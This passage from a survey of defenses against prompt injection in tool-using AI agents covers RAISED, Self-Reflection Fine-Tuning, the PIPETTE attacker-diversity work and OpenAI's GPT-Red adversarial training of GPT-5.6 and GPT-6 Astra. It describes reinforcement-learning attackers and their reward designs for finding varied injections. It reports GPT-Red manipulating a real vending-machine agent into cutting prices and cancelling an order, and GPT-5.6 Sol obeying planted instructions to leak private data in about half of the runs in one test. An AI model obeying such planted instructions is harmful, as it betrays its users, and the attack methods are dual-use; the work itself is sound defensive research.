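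Switching from Glaive to the model's own tasks raised clean utility by 3.1 points on AgentDojo and 7.0 on AgentDyn under DPO, and by 3.4 and 4.5 points under self-distillation. Switching from DPO to self-distillation on the same data added 1.0 to 1.3 points on AgentDojo and 4.4 to 6.9 on AgentDyn. The choice of training data therefore mattered at least as much as the training objective on AgentDojo, and about as much on AgentDyn.

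The content of the tasks seems to matter more than who wrote them. The researchers generated another set with the same model but without steering it toward legitimate guidance in tool outputs. Self-distillation on that set gave a clean utility of 80.8% on AgentDojo and 56.7% on AgentDyn, about a point above Glaive on each. Roughly three quarters of the benefit of the generated tasks thus came from deliberately including cases in which the agent should do what a tool output says. The difference between the two generated sets is well outside the variation between training runs on AgentDojo. It is less certain on AgentDyn, where it amounts to about two of 60 tasks and results varied by about two points from run to run.

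This experiment suggests that if a generator plants a hostile instruction in half of its tasks, it should also write tasks with genuine instructions in the same places. Otherwise, the agent may learn to ignore both. The experiment compared only two settings, so it doesn't show how many tasks with genuine instructions are needed.

### Static tests and learning from mistakes

All of these RAISED results use static attacks. Dhouib and colleagues also tried an automated attacker that adapts to the model, but in most configurations it never succeeded. They don't count this as evidence of robustness, because the attacker may have failed only for lack of a first success to learn from. Meta-SecAlign also stopped almost every fixed template, but better attackers later broke it. The method is also limited because the student copies the original model, including its mistakes, so an agent that picks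 the wrong tool on clean tasks will keep picking it.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning*, also plant instructions in records of tool use, but they teach the agent from its own failures. They started from 402 tasks carried out with real tool servers and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 38 malicious goals. At each step of an attacked run, the agent under training proposes three actions, some of which may obey the attacker. Claude then compares them with the correct action and writes a short reflection that recalls the user's goal, points out the planted instruction and predicts what the unsafe actions would lead to. If H_i is the history at step i, C_i the reflection and a_i the correct action, training minimizes

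L = −log P_θ(C_i | H_i) − log P_θ(a_i | H_i, C_i).

The agent learns to write such a reflection before it acts. This resembles supervised fine-tuning on another model's text, which hurt performance in the Glaive experiment, but Wang and colleagues report that the agents' utility remained competitive. Attack success on AgentDojo fell from 7.59% to 1.26% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 16.97% to 1.05% for Qwen3-8B.

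On the InjecAgent benchmark, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning succeeded in more than 60% of cases against Meta-SecAlign and in fewer than 20% against the Llama agent trained on reflections. InjecAgent mostly tests a single step, so an attacker might succeed more often when the agent's task is longer.

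## More attacks against more kinds of attack in the training data

A developer can train a second model to attack the agent, save every injection that works, and train the agent on those injections instead of on borrowed instructions or written templates. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested choosing the attacker by how often it succeeds, and found that one attacker can break twice as many tasks as another without producing a more resistant agent. They think the variety of the attacks matters more than the number.

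### Two attackers as suppliers of examples

*RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) introduces the first attacker, RL-Hammer, a language model that receives a malicious goal and writes several injections for it. Each injection gets a reward of 1 if the target agent carries out the goal and 0 otherwise, and Group Relative Policy Optimization makes the successful ones more likely. The researchers removed the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model because the penalty kept the attacker from specializing.

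The second attacker, PISmith, comes from Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*. It addresses a problem with strong defenses, which block almost everything, so that an attacker copies its few lucky successes and stops exploring. PISmith adds a bonus for unpredictable word choice whenever the attacker's output becomes too uniform. The weight of the bonus depends on the current success rate r̄:

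β(r̄) = β_base + (β_max − β_base) · (τ − r̄)/τ, for r̄ below a threshold τ.

Half of the extra weight remains halfway to the threshold, and only the small base weight remains above it. The pressure to explore therefore fades once the attacker has found something that works.

Both teams wanted to test defenses, and one working attack is enough to show that a defense fails. He and colleagues instead used the attackers to generate training data. They ran each attacker for 250 steps on 560 pairs of user tasks and attacker goals from AgentDyn. The targets were two undefended agents, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters and a Llama-3.1 model with 8 billion. They kept every successful injection from every step.

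They then trained each agent on each collection in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the agent learns to take the same actions in the attacked task that it took in the clean one. In reinforcement learning, the agent gets a reward of 1 if it completes the user's task without carrying out the attacker's, and 0 otherwise. Both methods also included clean tasks.

The test used 40 pairs from AgentDojo and three attacks absent from training. ChatInject is a static attack that imitates chat formatting. TAP and GENETIC are adaptive attacks that can make about 250 attempts per pair. In both, one small language model rewrites the injection after each failure and another scores how close the injection came to succeeding. The table gives each agent's worst case, the highest of its three attack success rates.

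| Agent and attacker | Training pairs broken | Examples | Worst case, reinforcement learning | Worst case, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, RL-Hammer | 33.39% | 4,282 | 27.5% | 15.0% |
| Qwen, PISmith | 68.75% | 7,132 | 47.5% | 12.5% |
| Llama, RL-Hammer | 25.18% | 1,671 | 25.0% | 15.0% |
| Llama, PISmith | 27.32% | 1,783 | 27.5% | 20.0% |

PISmith broke more training pairs on both models, but the agents trained on its examples were easier to attack in three of the four comparisons. The exception is supervised fine-tuning on Qwen, where they did slightly better.

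### How much 40 pairs can establish

The largest gap is on Qwen after reinforcement learning, where 19 of 40 attacks succeeded against one agent and 11 of 40 against the other. The 95% confidence intervals, roughly 33% to 63% and 16% to 43%, overlap. If the two agents were equally vulnerable and the pairs were independent, a gap at least this large would appear about 11% of the time (two-sided Fisher's exact test).

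Both agents faced the same 40 pairs, so comparing their results pair by pair could be more decisive. If the PISmith-trained agent fell for the attack in every pair where the other agent did, plus eight more, chance would produce such a result less than 1% of the time. If it fell for the attack in twelve pairs where the other agent resisted, and resisted in four where the other agent fell for it, the figure would be about 8%.

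The remaining gaps are one or two pairs each, including the one in PISmith's favor. Across all four settings, attacks succeeded 43 times out of 160 against the agents trained on PISmith's examples and 33 times against the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. The 40 pairs also overlap, since 17 of them share just two attacker goals. Each figure comes from a single training run.

On Qwen, breaking twice as many pairs and supplying two thirds more examples brought no clear benefit, but the experiment doesn't show that PISmith's examples are worse. On Llama, the two collections are nearly the same size, so the comparison provides little evidence about the effect of quantity.

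### Why a trained attacker repeats itself

An attacker earns no extra reward for finding a second strategy once it has one that works. Suppose it writes six injections for one goal. Three succeed by a familiar strategy, one succeeds by a new strategy, and two fail. The average reward is 4/6 and the standard deviation is 0.47, so each success has an advantage of 0.71 and each failure has an advantage of −1.41. The familiar strategy is therefore reinforced three times and the new one only once. After many such updates, the attacker can end up using only the familiar strategy.

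Wen and colleagues saw this in RL-Hammer. Each training run tended to settle on one pattern that worked for almost any goal, though different random seeds led to different patterns. In one run, the attacker added the same sentences before and after each goal, so the researchers note that a fixed template could have replaced the model.

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, found a similar narrowing in attackers that learn to get harmful requests past a chat model. Tava measured the average distance between the embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) of attacks on the same request. After 24 updates, this distance had fallen to 61% to 63% of its initial value for three attackers, while the success rate of their first attempts had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points.

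In a second study, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) concluded that attacks probably become less varied because only success is rewarded. Attacks that most resembled an earlier success worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than those that most resembled an earlier failure. The attacks also narrowed sooner when the defender stayed fixed. After 12 updates, an attacker facing a fixed defender had kept 50% of its spread, compared with 89% for one whose defender was also training. RL-Hammer and PISmith also faced fixed agents in the PIPETTE experiment. However, Tava ran each condition only once, and the attacks were harmful requests, not injections.

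Repetition brings back the coverage problem within the attacked examples. Adding more examples of a common strategy lowers the share of all the others and doesn't add any that are missing. The agents in this experiment may also have left most of their examples unused. The training settings for PIPETTE specify 200 steps with 12 tasks each, a quarter of them clean, which leaves about 1,800 attacked tasks. If the agents trained on the RL-Hammer and PISmith collections followed the same schedule, Qwen was trained on fewer than half of the examples in either one, so a larger collection could affect it mainly by changing the mix of strategies.

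### Measuring strategies instead of wording

Rewarding an attacker for varied wording does not solve the problem. Wen and colleagues tried four such rewards. Under one that penalized shared phrases, the attacker changed letter case and shuffled words. With a reward based on embeddings, it put an unrelated question before the same injection. In the second case, a language model judge's similarity score fell from 0.96 to 0.01, although the researchers read the attacks and found the same underlying strategy. The attacks still succeeded at least 97% of the time.

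He and colleagues try to compare how attacks work instead. Their method, adapted from research on jailbreaks, has four steps.

First, a language model reads each successful injection and explains how the text redirects the agent, without mentioning the particular task. One injection might make it look as if the user's task is already finished, while another might present the attacker's goal as a routine item in the task's records. The model writes several explanations for an injection that combines strategies.

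Second, the researchers turn the explanations into embeddings and learn a dictionary of 32 recurring components from them. If the columns of X are the embeddings, they solve

min_{D,Γ} ½‖X − DΓ‖² + α‖Γ‖₁.

The columns of D are the components, and Γ holds the weights used to combine them to rebuild each explanation. The second term pushes most weights to zero, so each explanation uses only a few components. A language model then names and describes each component, and the researchers merge near-duplicates.

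Third, they express a new injection's explanation as a mixture of the same components and pick the five that contribute most. Fourth, another language model reads the descriptions of those five components and grades from 1 to 5 how completely they account for the new injection. They rescale this grade to an explainability score E between 0 and 1. E should be near 1 for a reworded version of a known attack and near 0 for a new strategy.

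To compare the attackers, He and colleagues built a dictionary for each one from everything it had found so far, then scored how well the dictionary explained ChatInject attacks. The score should rise over time if an attacker keeps finding strategies that also occur in ChatInject. RL-Hammer's score leveled off at about 0.20 on Qwen and 0.35 on Llama. PISmith's scores stagnated or drifted down after the first 50 steps.

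The score falls as evidence accumulates even though the earlier attacks remain in the collection, so the fall partly reflects how the score is calculated. The researchers suggest that repeated strategies dominate the fit and leave less room in the dictionary for rare ones. They also haven't checked the grader against human judgments, which matters because Wen and colleagues' attacker fooled a similar judge.

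### Rewarding what the dictionary cannot explain

The attacker in PIPETTE, called PIPETTE-Red, earns an additional reward for coverage:

r_cov = s · (1 − E),

where s is 1 if the injection succeeds and 0 if it fails. Multiplying by s keeps the attacker from earning reward with novel nonsense.

In the example with six injections, suppose the dictionary fully explains the familiar strategy (E = 1) but only partly explains the new one (E = 0.25). The new injection gets a coverage reward of 0.75, and the other five get 0. PIPETTE-Red normalizes the success and coverage rewards separately and gives coverage half the weight of success. The new injection's total advantage is then about 1.83, compared with 0.48 for each familiar success, so training reinforces it almost four times as strongly.

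The dictionary has to change during training, or the attacker could find one strategy missing from it and repeat that strategy indefinitely. The researchers rebuild it every 25 steps from its existing records and any new ones it explained poorly. Keeping the old records prevents the attacker from earning the reward again by returning to a strategy it had dropped.

PIPETTE-Red's dictionary eventually reached explainability scores of about 0.60 on Qwen and 0.77 on Llama for the ChatInject attacks. Training on PIPETTE-Red's examples gave the lowest worst case in all four settings. After reinforcement learning, the worst case was 20.0% on Qwen and 10.0% on Llama. After supervised fine-tuning, it was 2.5% on Qwen and 5.0% on Llama.

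These results alone can't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity, because PIPETTE-Red also broke the most pairs and supplied the most examples, 8,299 on Qwen and 2,112 on Llama. The best comparison is with PISmith on Qwen, where the two attackers broke nearly the same share of training pairs (70.54% and 68.75%) and PIPETTE-Red's collection was only 16% larger. After reinforcement learning, attacks succeeded on 8 of the 40 pairs for the agent trained on PIPETTE-Red's examples and on 19 for the agent trained on PISmith's. A gap that large would occur by chance about 2% of the time, so this comparison is much stronger evidence that variety helps than the one between PISmith and RL-Hammer.

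The attackers also sampled differently. At each step, PIPETTE-Red made six attempts at each of 12 pairs, while the other two made 16 or 32 attempts at each of four pairs. On average, each training pair came up about five times for PIPETTE-Red and fewer than two times for the others. Some of PIPETTE-Red's advantage may come from spreading its attempts over more tasks, which a developer could do without any dictionary. Running all three attackers on the same schedule and training on equal-sized samples of their examples would test this. He and colleagues don't report doing so, but they acknowledge that low strategy coverage may not be the only cause of the differences.

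Earlier research on harmful requests sought more varied attacks by changing how the attacker learns. *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, a 2024 paper, uses a GFlowNet, which learns to produce attacks in proportion to their reward. If one strategy gets twice the reward of another, the attacker should use it about twice as often, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning tends to drop the weaker one. The researchers found the method hard to tune, so they collected the successful attacks and trained a new attacker to imitate them.

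### What resistance costs in ordinary work

The next table shows the share of AgentDojo's 97 clean tasks that each agent completed. Before this training, Qwen completed 61.9% and Llama 40.2%.

| Agent and attacker | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, RL-Hammer | 54.6% | 49.5% |
| Qwen, PISmith | 60.8% | 53.6% |
| Qwen, PIPETTE-Red | 59.8% | 58.8% |
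| Llama, RL-Hammer | 29.9% | 15.5% |
| Llama, PISmith | 25.8% | 16.5% |
| Llama, PIPETTE-Red | 35.1% | 29.9% |

In every comparison, agents trained with reinforcement learning kept more of their ability to complete clean tasks (those without attacks), while agents trained with supervised fine-tuning had a lower worst-case attack success rate. After supervised fine-tuning on RL-Hammer's examples, Llama completed only 15 clean tasks, down from 39, so part of its apparent resistance may come from being less capable. That doubt doesn't apply to the agents trained on PIPETTE-Red's examples, which in most cases completed more clean tasks than agents trained on the other collections and also resisted more attacks.

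The losses from supervised fine-tuning are a little surprising, because the agents were imitating their own earlier runs. Using a model's own answers had limited such losses in *Meta-SecAlign*, but it was not enough to protect Llama here. He and colleagues suggest that training on a recorded run gives the agent no feedback once it departs from the recording, so it may learn to stop whenever it reads something that sounds like a command. Reinforcement learning scores the agent's own choices, but with only one number per run, so an agent that ignores the injection and then gives up too early scores zero, just like one that obeys the attacker.

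### Separating the examples from the training method

PIPETTE's training method, PIPETTE-Blue, is meant to correct both weaknesses. In a short supervised stage, the agent first learns to check, before acting, whether the latest tool output contains an attempt to redirect the task and whether every planned action serves the user's request. The agent may use information from tool outputs to fulfill the request, but it must not take new goals from them. During the reinforcement learning that follows, a language model verifies that the agent still makes these checks.

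The method also scores individual tokens. In training, the developer knows exactly which text the attacker planted, so the agent can evaluate each token of its own reply under two hints, one telling it to ignore that text and the other telling it to obey. The score is

r_tok = log [ p(token | hint to ignore) / p(token | hint to obey) ].

If a token has probability 0.6 under the first hint and 0.1 under the second, its score is log 6, or about 1.8, and training makes the token more likely. A token that fits the attacker's task better gets a negative score. This method resembles the self-distillation in RAISED, but it contrasts two versions of the attacked context instead of matching the clean context.

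The researchers added these parts to Qwen one at a time, always using PIPETTE-Red's examples. They measured attack success rate and utility under attack with ChatInject on 420 AgentDojo pairs.

| Training | Attack success rate | Utility under attack | Clean utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2% | 31.9% | 61.9% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 3.6% | 45.5% | 59.8% |
| With the two questions | 2.4% | 56.9% | 60.8% |
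| With token scores as well | 1.4% | 58.1% | 64.9% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning on the examples accounts for about 95% of the drop in attack success. The two questions mainly help the agent finish the user's task under attack. The token scores recover some clean utility, but only four tasks out of 97.

ChatInject is a static attack, so this comparison probably understates what the method contributes. On Llama, reinforcement learning alone left a worst-case attack success rate of 10.0%, while the complete method reduced the rate to zero for TAP and 2.5% for GENETIC. He and colleagues don't report adaptive attacks against the complete method on the smaller Qwen, where reinforcement learning alone left a worst case of 20.0%. They also didn't apply PIPETTE-Blue to the RL-Hammer or PISmith examples. The experiments can't show whether a better training method could make up for a narrower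 collection of attacks.

### Results against attackers that keep searching

The final comparison used the same 40 pairs and added two larger models, Qwen3.6 (27 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS (20 billion). SecOPD is a defense that, like RAISED, trains the agent to act as it would without the planted text. Each cell under TAP and GENETIC gives attack success rate and utility under attack, in percent.

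| Agent and defense | TAP | GENETIC | Clean utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, none | 7.5 / 12.5 | 17.5 / 32.5 | 40.2 |
| Llama 8B, Meta-SecAlign | 2.5 / 15.0 | 12.5 / 17.5 | 29.9 |
| Llama 8B, PIPETTE | 0.0 / 25.0 | 2.5 / 30.0 | 41.2 |
| Qwen 27B, none | 40.0 / 97.5 | 70.0 / 97.5 | 93.8 |
| Qwen 27B, SecOPD | 15.0 / 95.0 | 30.0 / 92.5 | 84.5 |
| Qwen 27B, PIPETTE | 2.5 / 87.5 | 5.0 / 90.0 | 92.8 |
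| GPT-OSS 20B, none | 50.0 / 87.5 | 92.5 / 85.0 | 50.5 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, PIPETTE | 5.0 / 85.0 | 10.0 / 82.5 | 49.5 |

PIPETTE had the clearest effect on the two larger models, which were also much easier to attack before training. On GPT-OSS, it reduced the number of pairs on which GENETIC succeeded from 37 to 4, with almost no loss of clean utility. On Llama, GENETIC succeeded on one pair with PIPETTE and five with Meta-SecAlign. The two defenses also differed little under static attacks, which succeeded in 0.4% of cases with PIPETTE and 0.8% with Meta-SecAlign.

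PIPETTE did lower the larger Qwen's utility under attack, from 97.5% to 87.5% against TAP. These utility figures are high because the researchers, choosing the 40 pairs from those on which a static attack had already worked against the small undefended Qwen, preferred pairs on which that model had also completed the user's task. Because of this selection, the attack success rates are results from a stress test, not estimates for AgentDojo as a whole.

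PIPETTE also had some advantages over the defenses it was compared with. It was trained on AgentDyn, which extends AgentDojo, uses the same tools for email, calendars, banking and files, and has some similar attacker goals. The tasks are different, though, and PIPETTE kept the average success rate of static attacks below 2% on Agent Security Bench, a separate benchmark.

The attackers were weak by current standards, with 4 billion parameters and about 250 attempts per pair, and larger attackers with more attempts could find more successful attacks. *SecPO* (2026) reports that, with up to 800 attempts on AgentDojo, the strongest adaptive attack succeeded in 78.8% of cases against Meta-SecAlign and 8.8% against a Qwen3.6-27B agent trained on strong attacks that a search program had found in advance. That agent was also trained with a new objective, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the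 strong attacks alone. PIPETTE trains the agent only once, on attacks against the undefended version, so its training data can't include attacks on weaknesses that first appear during that training.

### A direct test with three and six strategies

In *ToolHazard*, Mou, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared training on different numbers of attack strategies more directly. Language models generated the environments, tasks and attacks, using six predefined strategies for presenting the attacker's instruction. The researchers trained one 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 agent on three of these strategies, another on all six, and a third only on tasks without attacks. They then tested all the agents on the three strategies that the first had not seen.

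| Training | Attack success rate | User tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.2% | 65.6% |
| Clean tasks only | 28.8% | 72.0% |
| Three other strategies | 26.9% | 73.3% |
| All six strategies | 25.5% | 74.6% |

Training on the three attack strategies used in the test lowered attack success by only 1.5 percentage points more than training on the other three. With 87 tasks and three strategies, that is a difference of about four runs. Training on tasks without attacks alone produced more than two thirds of the total drop in attack success.

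This result is weak support for training on a variety of attacks, but the test may have been too easy to show the value of variety. Two of the three unseen strategies begin with much the same framing as one of the training strategies, so the first agent had already practiced part of them. Attacks also still succeeded a quarter of the time against an agent that had practiced on all six strategies, which leaves a lot of room for better training.

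Across all six strategies in the same study, supervised training on clean runs lowered attack success from 36.1% to 22.5% for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen, but raised it from 25.1% to 29.9% for the 4-billion-parameter version. The smaller agent completed 38% of its tasks under attack before training and 67% afterwards, so it may have become able to finish more of what attackers asked.

Broader differences between attacks seem to matter more. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) covers models that rank search results or rate answers, which attackers can mislead by swapping words or inserting passages. Training against word swaps often did little to protect these models from inserted passages, and in some cases made them more vulnerable. Training on inserted passages was the most reliable protection against them, but it usually gave less protection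 against word swaps.

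## Ordinary training tasks turned into attacked ones at OpenAI

Most of the experiments so far used small models and a narrow range of tasks. OpenAI has used the same methods, a trained attacker and a mix of clean and attacked tasks, to train the models it sells. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes an attacking model that edits what agents read during OpenAI's ordinary training tasks. GPT-5.6, which was trained on these attacks, resists prompt injection much better than OpenAI's earlier models. But OpenAI has not published a comparison with a version trained without the attacks, so it is unclear how much of the improvement is due to them.

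### Editing one piece of an existing task

OpenAI has a large stock of tasks for training its models to browse, handle email, call functions and write code. Wallace and colleagues add attacks to these tasks instead of writing new ones for safety training. While an agent works on a task, the software pauses it at a tool call and lets the attacker edit one part of the tool's output. In the dinner example, the attacker might rewrite the body of the restaurant's email. In other tasks, it can edit the text of one website, the description of a calendar event or a few local files. It cannot change the user's request, the tools themselves, or privileged files such as a user's standing instructions to a coding agent.

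Let x be an ordinary task, A(· | x) the attacker's distribution of edits for that task, and x ⊕ a the task with edit a in place. The attacked part of the loss is then

E_{x∼D_clean} E_{a∼A(·|x)} [ ℓ(θ, x ⊕ a) ].

The outer average covers the same tasks as ordinary training, so the agent faces attacks in every kind of work it practices that involves outside content. When developers add a new kind of task, they can attack it with the same procedure. They can also reuse the task's check for success. For example, a program that tests whether the agent added the dinner to the calendar still works after the attacker edits the email. They only need to add a check for whether the attack achieved its goal.

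The attacked tasks cover the same situations as the ordinary tasks they are made from. The attacker still determines the range of strategies, so the narrowing that He and colleagues found in PIPETTE can happen here too. Any gaps in the ordinary tasks also carry over. For instance, if no ordinary task involves messages from other AI agents, no attacked task will either.

For some of the edits, the attacker uses an image generator to alter a receipt, a web banner or a scanned page that the agent will see. If it replaces an existing image, it has to preserve the facts the agent needs to solve the task. *AdvSim2Real* did not check whether the replacements met this requirement.

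OpenAI calls instructions planted in outside content "indirect" prompt injection. It also trains against "direct" prompt injection, in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions, and against harmful requests. GPT-Red has had less training with harmful requests, images and attacks spread over several messages.

### One round between attacker and defender

A round begins with a task, a defender (the agent under attack), a place for the edit and a goal for the attacker, such as sending simulated private data to an outside address. The attacker sees the user's latest message and the original email. It writes a draft and submits it through a tool that runs the defender. The tool returns a record of what the defender did, feedback from language model judges and often the probability the defender gave each token. The attacker can revise the draft and try again, or write a program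 that tests many versions at once. Once the attacker settles on a final version or runs out of time, the software discards the trial runs.

Programs and language models then check whether the final attack obeys the rules, such as those on length and format. The attacker gets no reward for an invalid attack. If the attack is valid, it is inserted into the email, and the defender continues the task from that point. The attacker gets a reward if the defender carries out the planted goal, and the defender gets one if it ignores that goal and completes the user's task. Reinforcement learning then updates both models.

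These rewards are not exact opposites. A defender that stops work denies the attacker its reward but fails the user's task, so it gains nothing by refusing everything. A defender that adds the dinner to the calendar but also sends out the private data has completed the task without resisting the attack. This could earn full reward in *AdvSim2Real*, but it does not meet the standard Wallace and colleagues describe.

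The trial runs make the attacker considerably stronger. In a test with a fixed, untrained attacker, revising one attack in response to the defender's behavior worked more often than using the same number of queries on independent attempts. The advantage grew with the number of queries.

### Many defenders instead of one

In preliminary experiments, Wallace and colleagues trained the attacker against a single defender, and the attacker often ended up repeating one narrow class of attacks. Training it against many defenders worked better, especially when they resisted different kinds of attack.

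A small calculation shows why this might help. Suppose a strategy works 90% of the time on one of nine defenders and 10% of the time on the others. An attacker that always uses it earns 0.9 on average against the first defender alone, but only about 0.19 across all nine. An attacker that finds a weakness of this size in each defender still earns 0.9, so training against all nine favors probing each defender before choosing a strategy.

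To see whether an attacker would learn to do this, the researchers trained one against nine fixed models and replayed the attacks it found for each model on the other eight. Some attacks failed on the other models, which suggests that the attacker had tailored them. This is indirect evidence of variety, because an attack can also fail on a second model by chance, and the researchers did not report the same measurement for an attacker trained on one defender.

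Letting the defenders learn also helped. Attackers trained against a fixed defender became good mainly at beating that defender and were more likely to repeat themselves. Tava found a similar difference between fixed and learning defenders in attacks on chat models. When both sides learned, later attackers did better against nearly all versions of the defender, old and new, so they had not simply forgotten earlier strategies while adapting to the latest weakness.

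### How strong the attacker became

GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5 and trained with roughly as much computing power as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on a production GPT-5 model. Its opponents included OpenAI's past models up to GPT-5.5. The researchers mixed in ordinary training tasks so that GPT-Red would not lose general skills.

OpenAI tested GPT-Red on scenarios from a public competition in late 2025, in which people wrote prompt injections against AI agents. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe the competition. They include researchers from the security company Gray Swan AI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, and the British and American governments' AI testing bodies. According to OpenAI's announcement of the project, *GPT‑Red* (2026), GPT-Red found a working attack against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human attackers.

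Some of this gap comes from being able to test attacks on the target. An untrained GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it had to write an attack without testing it, and much better when it could query the target. GPT-Red did better still. After practicing on a simulation, it also fooled a real agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item, order a new item and offer it far too cheaply, and cancel another customer's order. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

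### Training and testing GPT-5.6

After GPT-Red finished training, OpenAI used it to generate attacks for GPT-5.6's reinforcement learning. GPT-5.6 therefore seems to have trained against a fixed attacker rather than one that kept learning from it. The attacks were part of a much larger mixture of capability and safety tasks. OpenAI has not published the attacked share λ.

To test whether resistance carried over to harder attacks, the researchers measured how often each attack succeeded against a defender over several trials, then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of the attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out one dataset from each kind of work, such as web search and function calling, and all of the attacked agentic coding tasks. GPT-5.6's success rate against the attacks in these tests ranged from just over 50% to 89%. Not every failure was a successful attack, because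 grading errors and ambiguous cases sometimes make a perfect score impossible.

The coding test comes close to measuring the effect of leaving attacks out of one part of the training data. GPT-5.6 presumably practiced ordinary coding tasks but met these attacks only in other kinds of work, and its resistance in coding still rose above 50%. Some of what an agent learns from hostile emails and web pages therefore seems to carry over to code. Training a version with attacks on coding tasks would show how much leaving them out lowered resistance, and training one with no attacks at all would show how much had carried over. Holding out the strongest attacks and a whole domain makes the test demanding, but it also deprived GPT-5.6 of practice that OpenAI could have given it.

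The researchers then had GPT-Red attack OpenAI's models from GPT-5.3 onward in the competition's scenarios. It had all its tools, including trial runs against the target. The average success rate of individual attempts fell with each model and was below 4% for GPT-5.6. An attacker that can try repeatedly will succeed in a larger share of scenarios than that. The 84% for GPT-5.1 is the share of scenarios in which GPT-Red found at least one working attack, so the two figures are not comparable.

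TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the exact rates as 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol (the largest version), 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna (the smallest). The differences are small, but they fit the earlier evidence that more capable models are not reliably harder to attack. Direct injections succeeded against Sol only about 0.05% of the time.

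GPT-5.6 also resisted all the human-written attacks in the competition dataset, after a human corrected one grading error. This perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks because the attacks are static and predate the model, and Jain and colleagues found that saved attacks often fail on models other than their original target.

### Gains without a control

Wallace and colleagues compare GPT-5.6 with GPT-5.1, which had considerable robustness training but no attacks from a strong trained attacker. Resistance to direct injections that imitate the agent's own reasoning rose from 5.2% in GPT-5.1 to 95.9% in GPT-5.6. The models are several releases apart, so new data, better reasoning and other safety training could also have contributed.

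OpenAI's older tests suggest that at least some of the progress had other causes. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports how well models resisted known injections placed in the results of connected services, and stronger versions placed in search results and function outputs. The table gives the percentage of attacks each model resisted.

| Model | Connected services | Search and function calling |
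|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 64.9 | 42.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.1 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8 | 69.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100.0 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0 | 91.0 |

The largest gain on connected services came between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's paper says it began training on attacks from early versions of GPT-Red with GPT-5.2, but its announcement says this began with GPT-5.3. If the announcement is right, nearly all of that gain came from something other than those attacks. If the paper is right, GPT-5.2 through GPT-5.5 were all trained on such attacks, and comparing them with GPT-5.6 shows at most the effect of a stronger attacker.

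In one smaller experiment that isolated the choice of attacker, Wallace and colleagues trained versions of a small GPT-5-series model against a fixed attacker, a fixed attacker that could test its drafts, and an attacker that learned alongside the model. Training against the learning attacker produced the fastest improvement and the most robust model. This supports using learning attackers over fixed ones, but the experiment tested only direct injections. Every version also trained on attacks, so the experiment did not measure the effect of leaving them out.

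There is even less evidence on side effects. OpenAI acknowledges that a model can appear safer because it refuses more or does less. Its announcement states that normal capabilities were unaffected and that the company tested for excessive refusal, but gives no figures. The paper also describes a test for excessive refusal but does not report the result.

Those figures would matter because some agents trained with SecAlign and StruQ could no longer do ordinary work. A score on AgentDyn, where the agent must follow helpful instructions from third parties, would be especially useful. OpenAI's approach may well avoid this problem, since the defender earns reward only by finishing the user's task, and the clean tasks in the mixture presumably contain some outside instructions it should follow.

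### GPT-6 Astra and an outside test

OpenAI continued this kind of training with GPT-5.6's successor, GPT-6 Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to indirect injections generated by GPT-Red rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79%, which means the attack success rate fell by a factor of about 18. Because GPT-Red was used in both training and testing, the model may partly have learned to recognize patterns specific to GPT-Red's attacks.

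Gray Swan ran a more independent test, although OpenAI reports the results. It used 1,810 attacks selected from its own 2026 competitions, covering coding, computer use and tool use. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed was 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% against GPT-6 Astra.

The 27.0% does not contradict OpenAI's 3.77%, because the two figures count different things. If all scenarios were equally difficult and the attempts independent, a per-attempt rate p would give

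P(at least one success in 15) = 1 − (1 − p)^15.

A result of 27.0% then corresponds to p ≈ 2.1%, and 8.5% to p ≈ 0.6%. If some scenarios are easier to attack than others, the average per-attempt rates are higher. By this rough conversion, GPT-6 Astra improved about 3.5-fold on Gray Swan's attacks, much less than on GPT-Red's. The comparison is loose because the attacks and scenarios differ, but it suggests that OpenAI's own test overstates how much of the improvement carries over to other attackers.

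Resistance to attacks can also fall in an unfamiliar situation. OpenAI gave models a browsing task with no internet connection but with access to a simulated message board, which contained messages urging the agent to act improperly, for instance by disclosing private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed these instructions in 52% of runs. GPT-6 Astra engaged with the board in 27% of runs but never followed the instructions.

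OpenAI classifies this as unintended communication between agents, but it meets the definition of prompt injection, since an outsider's instructions reach the agent through content it reads. The researchers repeatedly revised the test to provoke failures, so the 52% rate is a poor guide to how often failures occur in normal use. Still, the model resisted more than 96% of attacks in one set of scenarios but obeyed planted instructions about half the time in another. The converted training tasks may not have included anything like the message board.

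Results from outside OpenAI are also mixed for later models. In the ANGLER test, GPT-6.1 Sol did well against planted page elements but much worse when the attacker could add text to the user's request.

### Earlier work on Gemini and Atlas

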